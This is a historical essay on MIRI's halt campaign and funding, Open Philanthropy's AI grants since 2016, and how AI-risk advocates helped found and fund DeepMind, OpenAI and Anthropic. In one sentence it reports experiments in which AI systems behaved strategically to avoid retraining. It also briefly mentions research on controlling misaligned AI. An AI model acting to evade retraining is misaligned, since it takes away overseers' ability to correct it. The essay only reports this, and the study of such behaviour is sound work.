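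### Paying for the campaign

At the end of 2024, MIRI held about $16 million, enough for just over two years. It did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for a campaign. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, slightly more than it had forecast, and expected its reserves to fall to $10 million by the end of the year.

In December 2025, MIRI therefore held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and needed another $6 million to have two years of reserves again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered $1.6 million of this if other donors matched it, leaving a total of $4.4 million to raise from those donors. MIRI also set a more ambitious target of $10 million. In June 2026, it reported that generous donations would allow "bigger, bolder plans".

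For 2026, MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, and most of that research is about governance.

### How close is a halt?

In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example draft of the international agreement MIRI wants, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. The team had also compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI had been campaigning for a halt since 2023, so the team's conclusion was not independent. The draft is more useful as an answer to people who say that nobody could write such a treaty.

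No major government has adopted the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat from AI in April 2026, where he called for international cooperation and said that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. The governance team welcomed a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on evaluating the risks of advanced AI, but requiring evaluations falls far short of a ban. MIRI collected statements made since 2017 by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in a memo, updated in October 2026, to show that China is willing to discuss global rules for AI. Such willingness would make a treaty easier to negotiate, but it does not show that China would agree to stop.

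AI companies and their staff have moved closer to MIRI's position than it could have expected in 2024. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, an option close to MIRI's off switch. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

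Dario Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky about alignment in 2013, called for a slowdown in September 2026 as head of Anthropic. In November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

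Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposals would let development continue under supervision. MIRI wants development to stop until people understand these systems far better, and a three-month wait would hardly achieve that. Supporters of a halt still have reason to back Amodei's law as a first step, because a government that could block one company's training run would have part of what it needs to stop them all. But they have reason to be wary of it if they share MIRI's fear from 2024 that weak laws use up the political will for strong ones.

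MIRI declared in the fall of 2026 that the global conversation on AI had begun. But according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), Soares, MIRI's president, had stopped saving for retirement and still thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left.

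## What did Open Philanthropy plan to fund in 2016, and what did it fund?

Open Philanthropy was one of MIRI's largest donors in the years before MIRI turned to campaigning. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had earlier advised people not to give MIRI money. In 2012 he was running GiveWell, and its readers kept asking him to evaluate MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute.

### The case against the Singularity Institute

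In May 2012, Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that donors would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding money than by giving it. He had three main objections to the institute's case for Friendly AI.

Karnofsky's first objection was that a Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute finished its theory and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked it, he put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

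Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool: it compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. He expected an AGI that worked as a tool to be much safer, and so useful for studying Friendliness that it would make any earlier theory obsolete. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would not apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the world would need security measures against them.

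His third objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to AGI, which he thought unlikely. He saw a more than 90 percent chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the institute itself. It had few endorsements from experts, and he saw no achievements to support its apparent belief that its people were unusually rational. It had also lost nearly $119,000 to theft in 2009, out of a budget of about $541,000. Muehlhauser, its new director, read a draft of the critique and said the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favor.

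He still considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that interested donors set money aside until they found better organizations to support.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI in 2007 and was puzzled that so few experts shared the worry. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had guessed the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His best guess at those counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents.

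*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky's longer account for Open Philanthropy, describes how this guess proved wrong. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly had no concrete reasons to dismiss the danger, but were uninterested in the question or feared looking unserious. Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its publication in 2014 and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, since MIRI had been making similar arguments for years without much success. Instead it attracted much favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem. The critics Karnofsky read did not convince him, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools.

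Reports from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that nobody had the missing counterarguments, because no academic field was responsible for the subject. Advances in deep learning and reinforcement learning also made him doubt his argument. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, so it might produce a good agent more easily than a good tool. Both methods also made it hard to see how a system reached its decisions.

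This recollection is fairly reliable, because his 2012 post records what he had thought before and he was admitting to a mistake. His reasons explain why he stopped dismissing the danger better than they show that the danger is real, since experts who have not considered a question can't confirm an answer to it either. His reasons also had little to do with the quality of MIRI's research, though he thought MIRI had become better run. But MIRI's staff had helped improve *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to persuade their future funder, by commenting on its drafts.

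### The plan of May 2016

Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" on 6 May in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defining it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In a second post that month, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he set out the plan and estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. He was moderately confident in this estimate and much more confident that the chance was at least 1 percent.

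He expected AI to do more good than harm. His main concerns were that someone might misuse transformative AI, and that a system could cause a global catastrophe by pursuing a goal its makers had specified badly. He did not think such an accident very likely, but he thought the stakes were so high that even a small chance mattered.

Open Philanthropy's main commitment to AI was the time of its senior staff, which was scarcer than money. Daniel Dewey, a former FHI researcher, would work on AI full-time, and the organization announced that Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would both give it significant time. Open Philanthropy expected to give at least $10 million each to criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity in 2016, but set no such figure for AI. It planned to formally review its progress after about a year and reconsider how to use its senior staff.

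Karnofsky expected to make four main kinds of grant:

- grants to existing groups and researchers that staff could assess quickly, which he called "shovel-ready"
- support for technical research on accident risks, for example through academic centers, workshops and calls for proposals
- independent analysis of strategy and policy, including the risks of misuse
- "pipeline building", such as fellowships for people who would understand both AI research and its dangers

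He left room for other opportunities. Since nobody could know when transformative AI would arrive or what it would look like, he preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios. This was one reason to increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks, since they would be available when needed even if their first projects proved useless.

Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI at that time would "probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive". It might slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people he funded to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could lead to premature regulation. He was still willing to fund careful analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if the only result was a case against intervention for the foreseeable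 future.

Before publishing the plan, the staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside their circle and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been very skeptical declined to talk. The conversations are therefore better evidence that researchers would cooperate than that they agreed.

The plan partly described what Open Philanthropy had already begun to do. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), it had contributed $1,186,000 to the institute's 2015 call for research proposals. Elon Musk paid for most of that program.

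### The grants, category by category

The table lists some of the main grants from 2016 onward under the categories of the plan.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Category in the 2016 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56 million | Technical research |
| 2016 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million | Technical research |
| 2016 | FHI | About $2 million | Existing groups |
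| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Existing groups |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | Existing groups |
| 2018 | Seven PhD students (AI Fellows) | About $1.25 million over five years | Pipeline building |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years | Policy analysis |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years | Existing groups |
| 2019 | Student program that became MATS | $250,000 | Pipeline building |
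| 2026 | Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Technical research |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Policy analysis |
| 2026 | Resolution | $160 million | Technical research |

**Technical research** began almost exactly as planned. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reported about $11 million in AI grants for 2016. About $8 million of that went to the two university centers, one led by Stuart Russell in Berkeley and the other in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was the leading figure. According to Dewey's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), machine learning departments already had people with the right skills. But a new field needs professors who can supervise students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to get without the others, though a funder could pay for all of them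 at once.

Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports that he had expected to give roughly as much in 2017 as in 2016, but AI grants rose to about $40 million because $30 million went to OpenAI. Another $6.5 million paid for technical research at a Berkeley AI laboratory, Percy Liang's group at Stanford, and MIRI.

The largest technical grants have since gone to independent nonprofits. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, which means getting useful work safely from AI systems even if they are misaligned. Resolution is a new organization for large-scale alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving. Open Philanthropy kept its 2016 aim but relied less on universities to achieve it.

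**Pipeline building.** Dewey announced in 2017 that he hoped to start a fellowship for PhD students, and Open Philanthropy chose the first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants in 2018. A much smaller grant, of $250,000 in 2019, may have mattered more. It went to a side project by some students connected with Stanford, who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, a research training program that began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several groups of about 100 a year and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would probably have entered the field without MATS, but this is still the clearest case of the plan achieving its aim.

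**Policy analysis.** Dewey admitted in 2017 that nobody at Open Philanthropy was sure how to build a field of AI strategy, and that its grants there were "scattered and experimental". No academic discipline combined the necessary knowledge of geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology. The Georgetown center was a much larger commitment. It studies security and new technology for policymakers, including competition between great powers, and much of its work is useful to people with no opinion about transformative AI. This suited Open Philanthropy, which wanted its grants to be useful in many scenarios.

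When Open Philanthropy looked back after a year, it felt better informed and kept its senior staff working on AI, but said that it could not yet point to any tangible impact. In 2017 it also completed an internal review of the impact of its AI grants and the lessons learned, but said only that it might publish a summary later. Outsiders could therefore see that it had decided to continue, but could not see most of the evidence behind that decision.

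### Paying for MIRI despite reservations

Karnofsky had come to believe in the danger from AI, but Open Philanthropy still doubted MIRI's research. It found the work especially difficult to evaluate, so it set up a review of five papers and results on agent foundations that MIRI considered among its best. Despite "strong reservations", it then recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI, less than a tenth of what the new Berkeley center received.

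Open Philanthropy had serious reservations about MIRI's research. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* (2016), its technical advisers thought that agent foundations had limited potential compared with other research. They agreed that it was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky's plan gave special weight to that 20-year window, so the advice made MIRI's current research a weak reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy cited other reasons, such as MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and the chance that its research would improve.

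Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI a year later. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, on the recommendation of a committee that assessed support for effective altruism. Its view of the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI had changed little. If spread evenly, the two grants came to about $2.6 million a year for most of 2019 and 2020, when MIRI was spending $6 million to $8 million a year.

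By 2019, MIRI was keeping most of its new results private, so Open Philanthropy, which had struggled to judge MIRI's published papers, was now funding research that few people outside MIRI could read. It was betting on the people at MIRI more than on particular findings, an approach Karnofsky had allowed for in 2016 when he wrote of supporting groups largely for their leadership and mission. The advisers' doubts about agent foundations look justified, since the leading AI companies chose deep learning.

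### How the view of regulation changed

Open Philanthropy moved slowly from doubting regulation to supporting some of it. Partway through this shift, Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and now made grants in AI policy, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that it was hard to find any policy goal that would clearly make transformative AI safer. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they might also increase it if development moved to countries with lower safety standards.

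He called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect of a policy might be positive or negative. This uncertainty greatly reduces the expected value of a grant. A campaign that has a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected value of 40 units. If it also has a 30 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 10. Muehlhauser therefore mostly funded research and training, along with advocacy for the few goals he thought likely to help, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are reliable.

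Muehlhauser already had an example of successful policy work. In 1991, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. After a briefing on the study, two senators introduced a law that same year to help dismantle and secure the weapons. By 2013, the resulting program had helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser wanted to fund analysis that might one day be as useful to legislators.

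By 2023, Open Philanthropy was treating government action on AI as a success. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) listed its grantees' contributions to the British AI Safety Summit and to an American executive order on AI. The Center for AI Safety, also a grantee, organized the one-sentence statement on extinction. Later grants included $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which according to Open Philanthropy promotes AI as a political issue and develops policy. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises governments. RAND's president spent the money on a center for technology and security policy.

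Berger and Oehlsen gave the reasons in a 2025 retrospective, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They cited the speed of progress, growing agreement among experts about the worst risks, and experiments in which AI systems behaved strategically to avoid retraining. They wrote that governments had "a crucial role to play" and could already use many policies to reduce the risks. Their list of valuable work included proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety practices, such as California's SB 53. They had funded only some of the work on this list, so it does not prove that they paid anyone to campaign for that law.

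This is less of a reversal than it appears. Karnofsky had opposed regulating the AI of 2016, which he thought posed few risks, and had planned to fund research into when that might change. Berger and Oehlsen remained skeptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks and, unlike MIRI, did not call for a halt. Attitudes to publicity changed more. Karnofsky had feared that drawing attention to the dangers would do harm, but by 2025 Berger and Oehlsen valued work that made the public more broadly aware of those dangers.

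### From $11 million to more than $1 billion a year

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has increased its AI giving very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written later in 2026, reports commitments for technical AI safety, security and building the field:

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for more than $1 billion |

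It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals exclude some of its policy work, and the AI totals for 2016 and 2017 covered a different range of grants, so the two periods are only roughly comparable.

Much of the growth began with a call for technical proposals in 2025, which offered about $40 million. It helped raise giving for technical AI safety, a narrower category than the one in the table, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in his annual letter that better AI models had made safety experiments easier. The main shortage was now of money and talent rather than useful research ideas.

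In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time helping to start organizations that could use more money later. But within months, it was on course to nearly triple. Coefficient Giving explained that transformative AI now seemed likely to come sooner, and that it wanted the field to be ready for a wave of new donors.

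The organization relaxed one of its 2016 principles to move faster. Karnofsky had wanted to seek a lot of advice and reflect at length before any major grant. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The organization approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. The change is reasonable if only a few years are left, though it gives staff less time to notice a mistake.

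The organization's retrospectives are favorable, as one would expect while it is recruiting staff and donors. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the 2016 forecast had felt very bold and now looked accurate or even conservative. But a forecast of "at least 10 percent" is hard to get wrong, because any higher probability also agrees with it. The decision to start early holds up better, because when ChatGPT appeared six years after the plan, there were researchers and institutions that could respond to it. Berger's letter is more persuasive because he admits that he had doubted his colleagues' work on AI, and that people who expected AGI soon had made better predictions than he had.

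### A plan that left the content open

This history fits well with what Mintzberg and Waters call an "umbrella" strategy, in which leaders set only broad targets and boundaries. Karnofsky's target in 2016 was a larger and better field, and his boundaries were that the work should address the very worst risks and be useful in many scenarios. He did not specify which theory of alignment was right, which research would succeed or what governments should eventually do.

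Open Philanthropy could hardly have written a detailed plan in 2016, because it would have had to predict language models, which now account for much of the field's work. Berger and Oehlsen recall that the organization gave its grantees a lot of freedom and funded many who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies, which they considered "a feature of our approach, not a bug". The grants to MIRI support this recollection, as does MATS, which began as an idea from outside Open Philanthropy.

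Open Philanthropy funded a narrower range of work in some areas than in others. Dewey described a "really personal, hands-on approach" to academic grants, because the problems he cared about were unusual and hard to explain. For technical research, he and his colleagues prioritized reward learning, which means teaching AI systems what people want through interaction, and making systems behave reliably in situations unlike their training. Professors chose their own projects, but they did so after long conversations with a funder who had definite preferences.

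A broad plan is also easy to fulfil, since almost any sensible grant fits it. Dewey saw this difficulty and proposed to track the field's growth, because nobody can rerun history to find out which grants made transformative AI safer. He acknowledged that growing the field might be the wrong strategy. The plan has succeeded by his measure, but a field can gain hundreds of researchers without solving its main problem.

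Coefficient Giving has recently begun to direct more of the content itself. Berger wrote that it had no "single theory of change" for AI and warned his staff against treating grantees almost like subcontractors, but he also wanted staff to take responsibility for whole problems. The organization now looks for founders to start groups that it thinks should exist. It has also closed its open call for policy proposals, explaining that this would give its staff more time to find and fill gaps themselves. With these changes, it is moving from an umbrella strategy toward what Mintzberg and Waters called a planned strategy.

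### The effects of one dominant funder

Karnofsky's plan depended on the field having few other funders, and that scarcity soon gave Open Philanthropy great influence over the field. Critics argue that a dominant funder can narrow a field without intending to, because researchers learn what its staff like and propose more of it, and a group it turns down may have no other funder to approach. In 2016, Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, since his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views.

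Berger and Oehlsen reply that they support people who disagree with them and with one another. They had funded the groups behind two papers whose findings conflicted on whether language models make biological attacks easier. They also ran an essay contest to test their views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged those views. These examples show that the organization tolerates disagreement about how large the risks are, but we learn less from them about the projects it rejected, or those people never proposed because they expected rejection.

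Ozzie Gooen wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thought Open Philanthropy had sent "very mixed messages" about AI safety and had given surprisingly little to technical research for several years, with perhaps one full-time grantmaker. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving and that they had been hard to hire. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

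Favaloro's second point is weaker than his first, because people are less likely to prepare a project when the main funder has almost nobody to read the proposal. Giving for technical AI safety more than tripled in 2025, when the organization asked for proposals and changed how it approved them. As Berger suggested, some of the projects it funded that year had only recently become possible, but that probably wasn't true of all of them. The shortage of staff time that Karnofsky recognized in 2016 had come to limit the whole field.

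Other funders are growing. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024, and the total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. But not all donors choose grants independently. In a call for policy proposals, Open Philanthropy said it recommended grants for several other philanthropists to fund, each of whom gave far less to the issue than it did. If they rely on its advice, their money may go to similar work.

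More grantmakers with different views would help more than another donor who follows the same advice, but they are hard to find. Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in the 2026 post *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* that they had extended their job application deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied.

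## How did people worried about AI come to help found and fund the companies that build it?

People worried about AGI helped found or fund three of today's leading AI companies: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of 2017 went to OpenAI, which was trying to build the technology that Open Philanthropy feared. The Singularity Institute had planned to build an AI itself, but neither it nor FHI had planned to help anyone else start an AI company.

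### An introduction at the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, came across the idea of AGI through a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to an article that Wei Dai cites in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky did not yet see AGI as a danger. Legg went on to propose a formal definition of machine intelligence in his doctoral thesis, which won him a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's speaker biography, *Shane Legg*.

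In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, needed money for a company that would try to build AGI, an aim few investors took seriously. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. Thiel's investment allowed DeepMind to begin work.

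Wei Dai looked online for Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction and found none. Yudkowsky may just have been doing a favor for people he met at a conference. He may also have thought that if somebody was going to start an AGI company, it should be people who understood the danger. Legg did understand it, and told LessWrong readers in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. The institute's strategic plan from that year supports neither guess, since it describes the Summit as a way to find supporters, sponsors and income for the institute. In this case the Summit and one of the institute's donors helped launch a separate AGI project, over which the institute had no control.

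### Musk, Altman and the fear of Google

Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history suggests this may have helped prompt Google to buy the company in 2014. Musk had also tried to buy it, but Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk, who had thought highly of Hassabis, turned against him.

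Musk and Page argued at Musk's birthday party in July 2015 about whether advanced AI threatened humanity. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by ABS News Service, opens with that party. According to the article, the people who most feared AI decided they should be the ones to build it, and distrust among them then fed the competition.

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, left better evidence of his motives because he wrote them down before OpenAI existed. In a two-part blog essay in early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. That May he emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so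 it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, together with several AI researchers and engineers. They feared AI but also had a commercial and scientific interest in it, and fear alone would not have attracted the researchers. Part of the fear came from the safety organizations. MIRI's staff had helped with the drafts of *Superintelligence* in the hope that influential people would take the danger seriously. Some of the most influential did, and they concluded that they should build AGI themselves.

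In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, had helped DeepMind get its funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably enjoying the irony, since Yudkowsky wanted companies like OpenAI to stop. The first claim is hard to believe, because Yudkowsky never trained a large model. The claim about OpenAI's origins is more credible, because it fits the essay and the email from 2015.

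### What Open Philanthropy wanted for its $30 million

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it saw fit. In addition, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He expected to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

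Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it made the grant mainly for the partnership with OpenAI, though it thought the money would probably do some good by itself. It believed that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan more than ten years ahead. A close relationship with a leading developer would help it respond to whatever happened, whereas a grant for one line of research would help only if that line turned out to matter.

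When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be the right approach, but also that it might be exactly the wrong one if safety required institutions to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some to arise. It saw their different starting assumptions as a reason for the partnership, since each side might learn from the other.

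None of the four kinds of grant in Karnofsky's 2016 plan involved funding an AI developer's general work, most of which was on making AI more capable. But the plan left room for other opportunities, so the grant was a deliberate choice that went beyond those four kinds while remaining consistent with the plan.

The explanation also disclosed unusually close personal ties. Amodei and Christiano were by then researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure did not make the advice independent. Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisers, including these two, in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two companies most worth being close to. The advisers may well have been right, and OpenAI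 did prove as important as they thought, but Amodei and Christiano were poorly placed to tell Karnofsky that his presence on its board would change little.

### Money, validation and a seat on the board

Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), a blog post from the month after the announcement, raised a different objection. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He doubted that OpenAI needed the money, and inferred that it was instead getting the field's main funder to publicly support its claim to be a safety project.

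Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has since argued that it did not speed OpenAI up. He considered it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money and set up its for-profit company sooner, or received more from its other donors. He also thought the board seat was not unusual, since new organizations commonly offer one to a major backer, and he remembered Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in.

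The 2017 document does not quite fit that memory, because it describes OpenAI asking for research money and Open Philanthropy proposing the partnership. Moskovitz's point about the size of the grant is also open to doubt. The $30 million was small next to the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, but it was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130.5 million that OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received in total donations. One of Moskovitz's critics compared AI research at that time to drawing balls from an urn at a million dollars a draw, with a small chance each time of a spectacular result, so that extra money bought extra draws. Moskovitz answered that OpenAI needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million, which would have been much easier than persuading someone to invest a billion.

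Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have survived without Open Philanthropy's money. Its founders were rich and well connected, and its researchers were in great demand. But his argument does not address the validation that the partnership gave OpenAI, which is harder to dismiss. Young researchers who worried about AI looked to Open Philanthropy for guidance, and they took its partnership with OpenAI as a sign that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. Open Philanthropy had listed better careers for safety-minded AI researchers among the benefits it expected.

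Very little is known about what Karnofsky did with his board seat. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to prove what any one director changes. According to one secondhand report, a colleague at Open Philanthropy believed the partnership had led to improvements but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review after three years, starting with whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI, but no answer seems to have been published.

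The public record from his years on the board is mixed. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft and released GPT-3 in 2020. It also did some of the most important alignment research of the period, including early work on training systems from human feedback. But Amodei and Christiano published the first major paper on that method only three months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so they must have begun the work earlier and would have done it without the grant.

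Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner joined the board that year. She had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and worked at the Georgetown center it funded. Her appointment kept someone from Open Philanthropy's circle on the board, but it would be wrong to call her its representative, because the 2017 explanation mentions no right to name a successor.

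On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive. The other two were Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so all four votes were needed. The four said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Toner later said, as an example, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. When executives warned that the dismissal could destroy the company, she answered that this would be consistent with its mission. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, and Toner lost her seat.

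Open Philanthropy had expected that a director could influence OpenAI's approach to safety. In November 2023 the directors used their greatest power, removing the chief executive, but the staff and investors would not accept the decision, and it was reversed in less than a week. By then, a director who wanted to slow the company down also had to contend with far larger financial interests than Karnofsky had in 2017.

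### From adviser to founder

Dario Amodei met MIRI's leaders in October 2013 as one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, and he was still advising it when he worked at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, a Chinese company. Open Philanthropy drew on his views in its first write-up of the risks from AI. He suggested there that if one country expected another to make a great advance in AI, this could upset relations between them and weaken nuclear deterrence. He thought this might be one of the most serious risks and one of the least studied.

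Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and rose to lead its research, including the work on GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister and several colleagues. They said they did so because powerful AI was coming whether or not they took part, much safety research needs the most capable models, and a careful company at the frontier could influence how its rivals behaved. Yudkowsky had told Amodei in 2013 that the builders of an AGI had to be cautious from the start. There is no sign that Amodei got the idea for Anthropic from that conversation, but someone who agreed with Yudkowsky on this point and disagreed with him about neural networks might well have started such a company.

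Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. He was a major donor to MIRI and had helped found CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Moskovitz also invested. Donors to the early safety community financed Anthropic at its founding, as Thiel had financed DeepMind, but this time they knew that safety was the company's main selling point.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy and spending time at a foreign policy institute. Carlsmith (2025) announced a similar move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated how soon and how suddenly powerful AI might arrive and how bad it might be, and he was going to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had wanted to improve career prospects at AI companies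 for people who cared about safety. It could hardly have planned for its own leader to join Anthropic, which did not yet exist and would later compete with OpenAI, the company Open Philanthropy was then funding.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Wei Dai has DeepMind and OpenAI in mind when he charges that MIRI's plan predictably drew others into a race and crowded out calls for a pause. In 2004 he had proposed that the institute instead put more effort into explaining the dangers of unsafe AI and look into ways of making people more intelligent.

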